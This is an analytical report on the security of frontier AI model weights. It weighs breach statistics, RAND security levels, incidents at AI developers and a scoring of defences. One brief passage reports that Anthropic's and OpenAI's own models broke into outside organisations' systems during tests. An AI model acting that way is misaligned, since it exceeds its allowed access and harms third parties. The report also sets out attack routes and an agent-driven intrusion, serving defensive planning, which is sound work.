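Attackers generally take the cheapest route that gets them what they want, so they may rarely break cryptography because of the attention it has already received. The low count therefore doesn't show that cryptography needs little attention. In the following example, 100 attackers want the same file and all know the cost of each route. The costs are invented, except for the $500,000, which is RAND's illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser.

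| Route | Cost with a strong cipher | Attackers who choose it | Cost with a weak cipher | Attackers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake job offer | $50,000 | 100 | $50,000 | 0 |
| Browser flaw | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Breaking the cipher | $1 billion | 0 | $1,000 | 100 |

With the strong cipher, cryptanalysis causes none of the breaches. If a manager saw that zero and cut spending on encryption, the result would be the situation on the right, where cryptanalysis causes all of them.

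Something similar has happened outside the example. Criminals attacked wireless networks through WEP once free programs made it easy, and malware authors used the Malaysian certificates with 512-bit keys. Attackers have also moved away from targets that became harder. Arkko and Farrell (2019), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, describe how better protection for internet traffic led adversaries to put more pressure on devices and on the central services that hold people's conversations. They write that attacks were "migrating towards the currently easier targets", but they still consider encrypted communication necessary and want it improved.

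The cheapest route also varies by attacker. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation may cost it far less than developing the capability did. An agency that had already found a practical attack on P-256 might spend less breaking another P-256 key than recruiting an employee. Criminals without that attack would keep using fake job offers, and their cases would dominate the public data.

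Most of those criminals also want a very different kind of victim. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, despite weak security, because someone attacking a large population has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

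An attack is profitable when the chance of success times the value of the prize exceeds the cost. If learning the name of a user's dog costs $1 and opens one account in 10,000, worth $1,000, the attacker spends $1 to gain an average of 10 cents. But an attacker who spends $1 million on a 5% chance of stealing weights worth $200 million, roughly what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train, gains an average of $10 million. Methods too expensive for mass crime, and therefore almost absent from general breach reports, could easily be worthwhile against an AI developer.

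*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes the related argument that attacks requiring separate effort for each victim are profitable only if the victims are worth much more than average and the attacker can tell who they are. A leading AI developer meets both conditions, since it advertises its best models and their value is held in a few files.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that ordinary internet users don't need to defend against every possible attack, because criminals can't make most attacks profitable. He accepts defending against every possible attack in high-assurance settings. Protecting model weights is much closer to that case, so a developer can't safely dismiss an attack just because it would be unprofitable against ordinary users.

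Still, there is a sound argument for spending less on *additional* cryptographic strength. In the example with the strong cipher, making the cipher ten times harder to break would not affect any attacker's choice. Making the fake job offer ten times more expensive for the attacker would raise the cost of the cheapest attack from $50,000 to $500,000. After that, spending more to defend against fake job offers would achieve little until the developer also dealt with the browser flaw. A low breach count may only mean that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, so it does not justify neglecting a defence.

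### Which rankings survive

These corrections could be used to justify almost any fear, because nobody can prove that a hidden attack is absent. But a security team has a limited budget and has to set priorities. There is no better public evidence about real attackers than the breach record, and without it, the team would have to choose by intuition or by whatever was in the news. A more practical approach is to ask how wrong the record would have to be to change the team's decision.

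Suppose, as in the last section, that cryptanalysis causes one in 1,000 known breaches. Software flaws cause 310 in 1,000, by Verizon's figure. If the two were actually equally common, a breach by cryptanalysis would have to be 310 times less likely to become known than one through a software flaw. That seems implausible for ordinary companies, because most of their attackers are criminals with no access to secret mathematics. It is harder to dismiss for state operations against a few valuable targets, where nobody outside government knows what figure should replace the one in 1,000.

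Insider acts were the first way in for 6% of Mandiant's investigations, compared with 32% for software flaws. If insider cases were about a fifth as likely to be discovered as those involving software flaws, the two would be equally common. That is quite plausible, since insiders use access they are supposed to have, and some spies in Herbig's database went undetected for decades. If insider cases were a tenth as likely to be discovered as all other cases, correcting for this would raise their share to 39% and lower the share for software flaws to 21%. The order of the common causes is therefore much less certain than the low position of cryptanalysis.

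Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. RAND included an attack method in its list of 38 if it had a public example, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several testified to real cases that had never become public. The list therefore covers attacks that a breach count would miss, but it relies partly on testimony that outsiders can't check.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and about what less capable attackers could do. They disagreed more about state attackers, physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of insiders. Their views differed especially widely on having many zero-days available at once and on reading secrets from a machine's electrical or other emissions. Many of the attacks they disagreed about most are also ones that breach reports are likely to miss.

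Only eight of the 38 methods were likely to be feasible for states but infeasible for all three lower grades of attacker. Criminals or other less capable attackers could plausibly use the other 30, so public cases are at least relevant to most of the list. A developer trying to reach SL3 can learn a good deal from those cases, but one trying to reach SL4 or SL5 also has to plan for methods that may have no public count.

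## What AI developers have lost and how well they are defended

AI companies are publicly known to have lost control of unpublished model weights at least three times: NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The Meta and Mistral weights probably came from people who had permission to have a copy. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although all three have lost other things.

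### Three sets of leaked weights

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, reported in October 2022 that an intruder had got into its code repositories. The weights of its image model soon appeared in a torrent, which no single website can take down because users share the files directly with one another. It is unclear how the intruder first got in.

In February 2023 Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Nobody has established who it was. If an approved researcher leaked the files, it was an insider act by a partner, and if that researcher had lied to get approval, it was also social engineering. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. It published the next version openly that July,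 so the leak probably hurt Meta much less than a similar leak would hurt a company that sells access to its models.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected Mistral had made it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify whose copy leaked. A watermark may discourage a customer's employee who fears being identified, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the leaked model.

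Meta and Mistral had handed over complete weight files, so their own network controls could no longer protect those files. A developer that keeps its weights only on its own servers avoids this risk. One that also offers its model through outside cloud companies has to rely on their security as well as its own.

### Designs and discussions

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Over the next year he took more than 1,000 files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he took a senior role at one Chinese AI company and founded another.

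Google investigated in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, after learning that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. Investigators found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so he appeared to be at work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

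Ding's files were small and he had legitimate access to them, so a limit on large transfers would not have stopped him. A weight file would have been harder to take this way, because a terabyte is too large to paste into a notes program. But the designs he took could help a competitor build better computing systems for all its later models.

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024 after people inside the company talked to a reporter. OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and no customer information had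 been stolen.

### Keys and suppliers

Someone with a key to a developer's programming interface (API) can use a model without having its weights. In March 2025 the security company GitGuardian warned an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that he had published a private API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key still worked almost two months later and gave access to dozens of private models, some of them unreleased. There is no public evidence that a thief used it.

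In November 2025, attackers breached Mixpanel, an analytics company that supplied OpenAI, after sending deceptive text messages to its staff. They obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's API, but not passwords, API keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, but a list of people who build products on its models would still help someone write convincing phishing emails.

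A more serious case involved contractors at firms that rate and label the answers of Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few of them exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get weights or customer data.

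This case resembles the invented incident used earlier to test the cause classes, in which a caller found an access token at a labelling firm. Here the contractors were already insiders, so the case counts as an insider act, a software flaw and a key compromise. Anthropic could cancel the key, which it could not have done with stolen weights.

SiliconANGLE (2026) covered a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 22 April. A security specialist it quoted thought the access required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". This may be the same incident, although guessing a web address differs from exploiting a flaw.

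About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The labelling firms, not Anthropic, vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its August 2026 risk report that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. Very few of the workers would have been anywhere near the weights, but an attacker looking for a first way in would have had many possible employers.

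### The intrusions of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral did the work under an Anthropic programme that pays outside researchers to find weaknesses.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours don't cover the whole effort. The agents succeeded through ordinary business programs from other companies, which neither side has named. This breach therefore counts as a software flaw, through a supplier.

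Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but denied that they had reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes a representative as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day.

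Both companies have reasons to present the incident in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, gave a more independent view after reviewing the draft report for the Washington Post. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered outside software a hard problem for every company but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

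The result is fairly encouraging about the weights, since the direct attack failed and the indirect one reached only office systems. But a real attacker would have kept going and would not have reported the flaw. Staff records and internal messages can show who works with the weights. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 got similar information from one engineer's infected computer before they approached a second engineer.

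OpenAI had two incidents that autumn. Yildirim mentions an "ethical hack", reported in September, in which researchers used software flaws to expose several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and the FBI was exploring whether the engineer had meant to pass information to the Saudi government. TechSpot reported at the time that OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Although a hidden microphone can't capture weights, it could pick up plans, the names of people with access, or complaints about weak controls.

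In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests (Fortune, 2026). Developers therefore now have to treat agents with credentials as a new kind of insider. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pressed Anthropic on which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### Eleven cases

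| Date | Developer | What others obtained or could reach | Cause class | Through a supplier or partner | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Designs for AI computing systems | Insider act | No | Ding's pitch to investors |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Weights and source code | Unknown | Unknown | The company's notice and a public torrent |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Internal forum | Unknown | Unknown | Press report in 2024 |
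| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Insider act, probably | Yes | Public torrent |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Insider act | Yes | Public upload |
| Spring 2025 | xAI | Use of private models | Key compromise | No | Security company found the key |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | API customers' contact details | Social engineering | Yes | Notice to customers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | Insider act, software flaw, key compromise | Yes | Outside tip |
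| September 2026 | OpenAI | Employees' ChatGPT accounts | Software flaw | Unknown | Researchers |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Business systems | Software flaw | Yes | Monitoring and the researchers |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Conversations, allegedly | Insider act, allegedly | No | Arrest |

Eleven cases are too few to rank causes. Five came through a supplier or partner, but with a sample this small the true share could be from about 20% to 70%. The sample also isn't random. Anthropic and OpenAI account for six of the eleven cases, perhaps because journalists and security researchers watch them most closely.

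Cryptanalysis does not appear in the table. But nine of the cases have a known or alleged cause, and by the formula used earlier for counts of zero, that is only enough to rule out that cryptanalysis causes more than about 28% of such breaches.

No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is known, but that is only mildly reassuring. The period from 2023 to 2026 covers about 12 company-years for the three companies. Even if every theft became public, a record of no thefts over that period would be compatible, by the same formula, with a risk of up to about 22% a year at each company, or roughly one theft every five years.

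Many thefts would probably not become public. If only half did, the upper limit would rise to 44% a year, and if fewer than about one in five did, the record would set no limit. All three known weight leaks became public because somebody posted the files for anyone to download, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do.

These cases still help developers find weak points. Trusted partners have leaked weights, contractors have reached a restricted model, and an engineer inside a leading company copied secrets for a year. Developers can check whether the same routes are open in their own systems without knowing how common such breaches are.

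### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the report. SL3 should protect against criminal syndicates, but not against skilled state groups.

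Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, she recommended isolating systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and restricting employees' access, but acknowledged that these steps could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

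Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, objecting that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the rating's precision, since an outsider can't see whether staff follow the two-person rule or how many exceptions a firewall has. But the lack of access could make a company look better or worse than it is. DigiNotar was breached even though its network diagram followed good practice, and the CIA network from which the Vault 7 files were stolen had passed the agency's own certification.

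Anthropic agrees that it can't reliably stop the most capable attackers. The remaining disagreement is over whether it fully reaches SL3.

### What the companies state about their own security

Since May 2025 Anthropic has applied its own ASL-3 standard to its more capable models. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3, and it covers both security and limits on what customers can do with a model. When Anthropic introduced the standard, it described the security part as protection against "non-state threat actors".

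Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report. The protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic stated that no leading developer, itself included, could yet protect against those attackers.

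The exclusion of insiders could apply to many people. In 2025 Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. If the August report uses the same definition, the standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders who use the access that comes with their jobs, so Anthropic's own description of its scope supports a rating somewhat below full SL3, regardless of what RAND's reviewers could see.

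An attacker can be out of scope and still run into the controls. The August report lists ten:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outgoing bandwidth limits | Restrict how fast data can leave the network |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person to agree before someone can access the weights |
| Program allowlists | Let computers run only approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical device at login |
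| Device authorisation | Admits only approved computers |
| Storage location restrictions | Limit which cloud storage locations staff can use |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes privileged cloud users prove their identity again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Puts barriers between parts of the network |
| Central monitoring | Looks for unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Reject privileged operations from unapproved locations |

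Several of these controls address failures described earlier. For example, hourly re-authentication would have given the Bybit attackers less time to use the login tokens they took from a developer's laptop. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version, and according to ai.rud.is, readers can't tell which six. Those caveats could matter more than the controls themselves, as DigiNotar's firewall exceptions did.

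Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder because it keeps adding computers at outside providers whose security varies, and because better models help attackers. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it blocks other ways to misuse or imitate its models, including distillation (training another model on their answers).

Keeping a model private doesn't remove the risk that its weights will be stolen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding and other work. That model's weights are as readable on the servers that run it as those of a public model.

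OpenAI has been less specific about which attackers it can stop. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most capable models, requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes practices such as restricting access, separating systems and arranging outside audits, but it doesn't tie them to RAND's levels or exclude particular attackers by name. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA to strengthen its defences. This suggests that OpenAI takes foreign spies seriously, but it doesn't show that the company can stop them.

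Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with a major cyberattack, at least SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and at least SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and the framework doesn't state which level Google has reached.

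## From the breach record to an order of priorities

A developer at or just below SL3 can't fix everything at once, so it has to decide what to fix first. The breach record helps, but most of it concerns cryptocurrency, certificates and customer data. To apply it to weights, a developer needs a list of the ways someone could steal them and some idea of how weights differ from other secrets.

### The 38 routes to a weight file

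RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has the fullest public list of such routes, with 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in encryption or authentication |
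| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model on the first one's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a line |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Altering code that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Some of these routes don't fit the six cause classes. A burglar who steals a server, for example, is not an insider and doesn't need a software flaw. Burglaries rarely appear in breach reports, but a state could attempt one.

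For each route, RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation by a given grade of attacker would succeed. They used a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to defeat. They counted an operation as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

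| Route | Criminals or insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Exploiting an unpatched flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
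| Exploiting weak encryption or authentication | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Breaking into protected hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

The experts thought a state would probably succeed with either a deceived employee or a zero-day, but they scored the chance of success, not how often states use each method. Multiplying the figures for two steps would be a mistake, because each estimate already allows for any earlier attacks that the step depends on.

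The 40–60% estimate for weak encryption or authentication covers faulty login systems as well as broken ciphers. It would seem far too high beside the breach record if it covered cryptanalysis alone. The low scores can also mislead, because RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" even though it covers chances of up to 20%. If ten criminal groups each had an independent 10% chance of getting a spy hired, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

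The experts gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80% chance of succeeding by 20 of the 38 routes. If a developer closed five routes, the attacker would still have at least 15 good options.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their 2026 study of stolen training methods came to agree that insiders are a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves a lot of effort. They disagreed along professional lines about state attackers and side channels (such as a machine's radio emissions). Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. The intelligence veterans may know of unpublished attacks, but they may also be used to budgets that few companies have.

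Neither study ranks the measures within a security level. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. A developer therefore has to decide for itself which measures to prioritize.

### How weights differ from keys, coins and certificates

Weights are much larger than most secrets. A private key takes up a few kilobytes at most, whereas the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Even a copy compressed to 2.5 bits per number would take up about 0.9 terabytes, so a thief needs time as well as access. A stolen password or a deceived employee is therefore a little less dangerous for weights than the exchange thefts suggest. Size gives less protection against an insider who can plug in a portable drive, and none against a partner who already has the file.

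Weights are also in constant use. An exchange can keep most of its coins in an offline wallet, but a developer can't answer customers' questions with weights that stay offline. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public service, and use at another organisation's site. Each setting adds servers, software and administrators, so software flaws and insider acts matter more. Encrypting stored files matters less, because an attacker can look for a server that has already decrypted them.

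Most staff who work with a model don't need to read its whole weight file, so the developer can let them run the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. This wouldn't work as well for the model's architecture, which many engineers need to see and some could memorise.

Copying weights leaves no public trace, unlike moving coins on a blockchain. Ransomware gangs appear often in the general surveys partly because they announce themselves. Quiet methods such as insider acts, logins with stolen credentials, and cryptanalysis of intercepted traffic therefore matter more for weights than breach counts suggest.

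A developer can't freeze or revoke stolen weights the way token issuers froze some of Binance's coins and DigiCert revoked its certificates, so a defence has to work before the transfer finishes. Attacks that have to work only once therefore matter more, such as using a stolen decryption key or getting one false request past an approver.

Finally, newer models soon overtake old ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with computing prices unchanged, reproducing the performance of a $200 million model would cost about $25 million two years later. This makes it less worthwhile to record encrypted traffic to decrypt years later, and makes a long-serving insider more dangerous, because they can copy each new model as it appears.

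| Difference | Cause classes that matter more | Cause classes that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Terabytes in size | Insider act | Social engineering and key compromise, when the attacker is remote and has little time |
| In constant use | Software flaw, insider act | Cryptanalysis of stored files |
| Copied without a public trace | Insider act, key compromise, cryptanalysis | None |
| Impossible to revoke | Key compromise, social engineering | None |
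| Soon overtaken | Insider act | Cryptanalysis of old recordings |

Insider acts move up in four of the five rows. That is a reason to give them more weight than their 6% share of Mandiant's investigations alone would suggest, although the table can't show how much more.

### Scoring six defences

A simple way to compare defences is to calculate

score = share of attacks addressed × effectiveness ÷ cost

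The share is the percentage of attacks that begin in a way the defence is meant to stop. Effectiveness is the fraction of those attacks that it stops. Cost includes money and lost working time, measured as a multiple of the cheapest defence's cost.

The example uses a separate mix of attacks for each kind of attacker. The criminal mix comes from the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, with phone and email phishing combined. Mandiant gave no figure for cryptanalysis, so the 0.1% is an assumption taken from the earlier example of one breach in 1,000. The figures in the state column are all assumptions. They give more weight to insiders and software flaws because a state can spend years recruiting someone and can develop or buy zero-days.

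| First way in | Criminals | State (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by phone or email | 38% | 20% |
| Stolen credentials | 16% | 10% |
| Insiders | 14% | 25% |
| Suppliers and partners | 17% | 20% |
| Software flaws | 6% | 20% |
| Cryptanalysis | 0.1% (assumed) | 2% |
| Other | 8.9% | 3% |

All the effectiveness and cost figures in the next table are assumptions too. "Hardware isolation" means keeping weights on machines whose hardware restricts what can leave them, even if an administrator tries to copy the weights.

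| Defence | What it addresses | Effectiveness against criminals / a state (assumed) | Cost (assumed) | Score against criminals | Score against a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing | Deception, stolen credentials | 70% / 30% | 1 | 37.8 | 9.0 |
| Fewer people with access, and two-person approval | Deception, stolen credentials, insiders | 60% / 40% | 2 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Hardware isolation | Everything except cryptanalysis and "other" | 80% / 60% | 10 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
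| Tighter limits on suppliers | Suppliers and partners | 60% / 40% | 2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Patching and fewer exposed systems | Software flaws | 70% / 30% | 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Replacing weak public-key methods | Cryptanalysis | 90% / 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

For example, better logins address 54% of the criminal attacks (38% + 16%), and 54 × 0.7 ÷ 1 = 37.8. If the attacker is a state instead of criminals, the top two defences swap places and the other four stay in the same order.

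However, these scores treat each defence as if it were the only one. Better logins and two-person approval stop some of the same attacks, so building one reduces the value of the other. If the developer builds the highest-scoring defence, recalculates the remaining attacks and repeats, hardware isolation drops to fifth place against criminals, just behind patching. Against a state, it is almost tied with limits on suppliers for third place, at about 4 points each.

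The low score for replacing weak public-key methods depends heavily on the assumption that cryptanalysis makes up 2% of a state's attacks. At 10%, which public breach data can't rule out, the replacement would score 9, the same as better logins. The low score is a poor reason to delay the work, since it is fairly cheap and the companies that found the 2026 weaknesses are already doing it.

The table omits one promising defence, a cap on the data leaving the weight servers, because experts disagree too much about it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought a cap would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. If a cap addresses the same 91% of criminal attacks as hardware isolation, then 60% effectiveness and a cost score of 1 would give it a score of about 55 and put it first. With 10% effectiveness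 and a cost score of 5, it would score about 2 and come near the bottom. A developer can settle much of this disagreement by measuring how much data its own servers need to send.

### People and keys first

Those who want to start with people and keys can cite both individual breaches and incident counts. Deception, stolen credentials and insiders account for 68% of the cloud intrusions in the example. The attackers who robbed Ronin, Bybit and Binance all began by deceiving someone. Two-person approval also works against insiders and against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

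The example supports this view for both attackers without relying on very optimistic assumptions. Against criminals, better logins rank first unless they are less than about 38% effective. Access limits rank above hardware isolation unless access limits are less than about 21% effective.

It is less clear how far a developer should cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying it should make a smaller number easier to accept. The limits also have to apply to senior people. Peter Williams, who sold exploits from the company he managed, would have been one of its most trusted employees.

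Even with the generous estimate in the example, access limits fail to stop 60% of a state's attempts through insiders. A foreign intelligence service could also defeat a two-person rule by getting two cooperating employees hired.

### Patching and fewer exposed systems first

Patching scores poorly in the example because software flaws accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated. For a developer that runs its own data centre, their 32% share across all of Mandiant's investigations is probably the better guide.

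Using Mandiant's overall shares, with the same effectiveness and costs, changes the order:

| Defence | Score with cloud shares | Score with overall shares |
|---|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing | 37.8 | 18.2 |
| Patching and fewer exposed systems | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| Fewer people with access, and two-person approval | 20.4 | 9.6 |
| Hardware isolation | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Tighter limits on suppliers | 5.1 | 1.5 |

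Patching rises from fifth place to second. The type of infrastructure therefore affects patching's rank more than changing the attacker from criminals to a state did. A developer that uses both rented and owned servers could reasonably calculate a separate order of priorities for each.

Patching does nothing against a zero-day, and the experts gave states a better than 80% chance of finding and using one. Removing an unnecessary service protects even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. RAND makes reducing exposure the main theme of SL3 and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argued that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability." If removing systems raised the effectiveness of this defence against a state from 30% to 60%, its score would double to 6, slightly above hardware isolation.

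### Hardware isolation first

The first reason for hardware isolation is that a state can bribe or threaten an employee. That employee can pass a login check and may know how to get a second approval. The experts put a standard state operation's chance of success at 60–80% with either bribery or extortion. At SL4, RAND calls for specialised hardware to enforce the rules at the most important points, where it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware.

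The scoring formula is biased against this view because it assumes that attackers who fail give up, whereas a state can try another route. Suppose a state tries all five main routes (deception, stolen credentials, insiders, suppliers and software flaws), and each has an independent 30% chance of leading to the weights. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. Each defence reduces the chance of success on the routes it addresses by its assumed effectiveness against a state.

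| Defences in place | Total cost | Chance that the state gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83% |
| Access limits | 2 | 73% |
| Logins, access limits, supplier limits and patching | 7 | 59% |
| Hardware isolation | 10 | 47% |
| All five | 17 | 29% |

Access limits are still the best first purchase, because they reduce the risk by five percentage points per unit of cost. But hardware isolation reduces it by 3.6 points per unit, slightly more than the four cheaper defences combined. Against an attacker who keeps trying, one expensive barrier that covers every route can be worth as much as several cheap barriers on different routes.

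This result depends on the isolation working as intended. DigiNotar's hardware security module (HSM) signed false certificates without releasing its keys, and isolated weights would have a similar weakness if one administrator could change the rules for exporting them. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 40–60% chance of breaking into protected hardware. If isolation stopped only 20% of attempts on each route, the state's chance of success would be about 75%, and spending 10 units on isolation would be much worse than spending 7 on the other four defences.

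Isolation is also slow to build. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next major step, but in 2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. Hardware announced since then has brought it closer, although a developer still has to fit it into data centres that serve customers all day. It makes sense to start planning for isolation early and build the quicker defences in the meantime.

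### Limited spending

Some people would limit spending on protecting weights, because perhaps no company can stop a determined state. RAND's benchmarks include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an independent 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. Going from four layers to eight would then reduce the risk by less than one percentage point. If the layers share an administrator or a supplier, the extra ones may help even less.

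But the difficulty of reaching SL5 is a poor argument for stopping at SL2, because a defence that a state can eventually defeat may still be worth having. Reaching SL4 would probably force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations instead of one of its many standard ones. Delaying a theft can also help. If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months as methods improve, an eight-month delay halves the training cost that the thief avoids.

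The other argument for limited spending is that a rival may not need the weights, because it can use distillation (training on another model's answers) instead. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this to American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies have obtained billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

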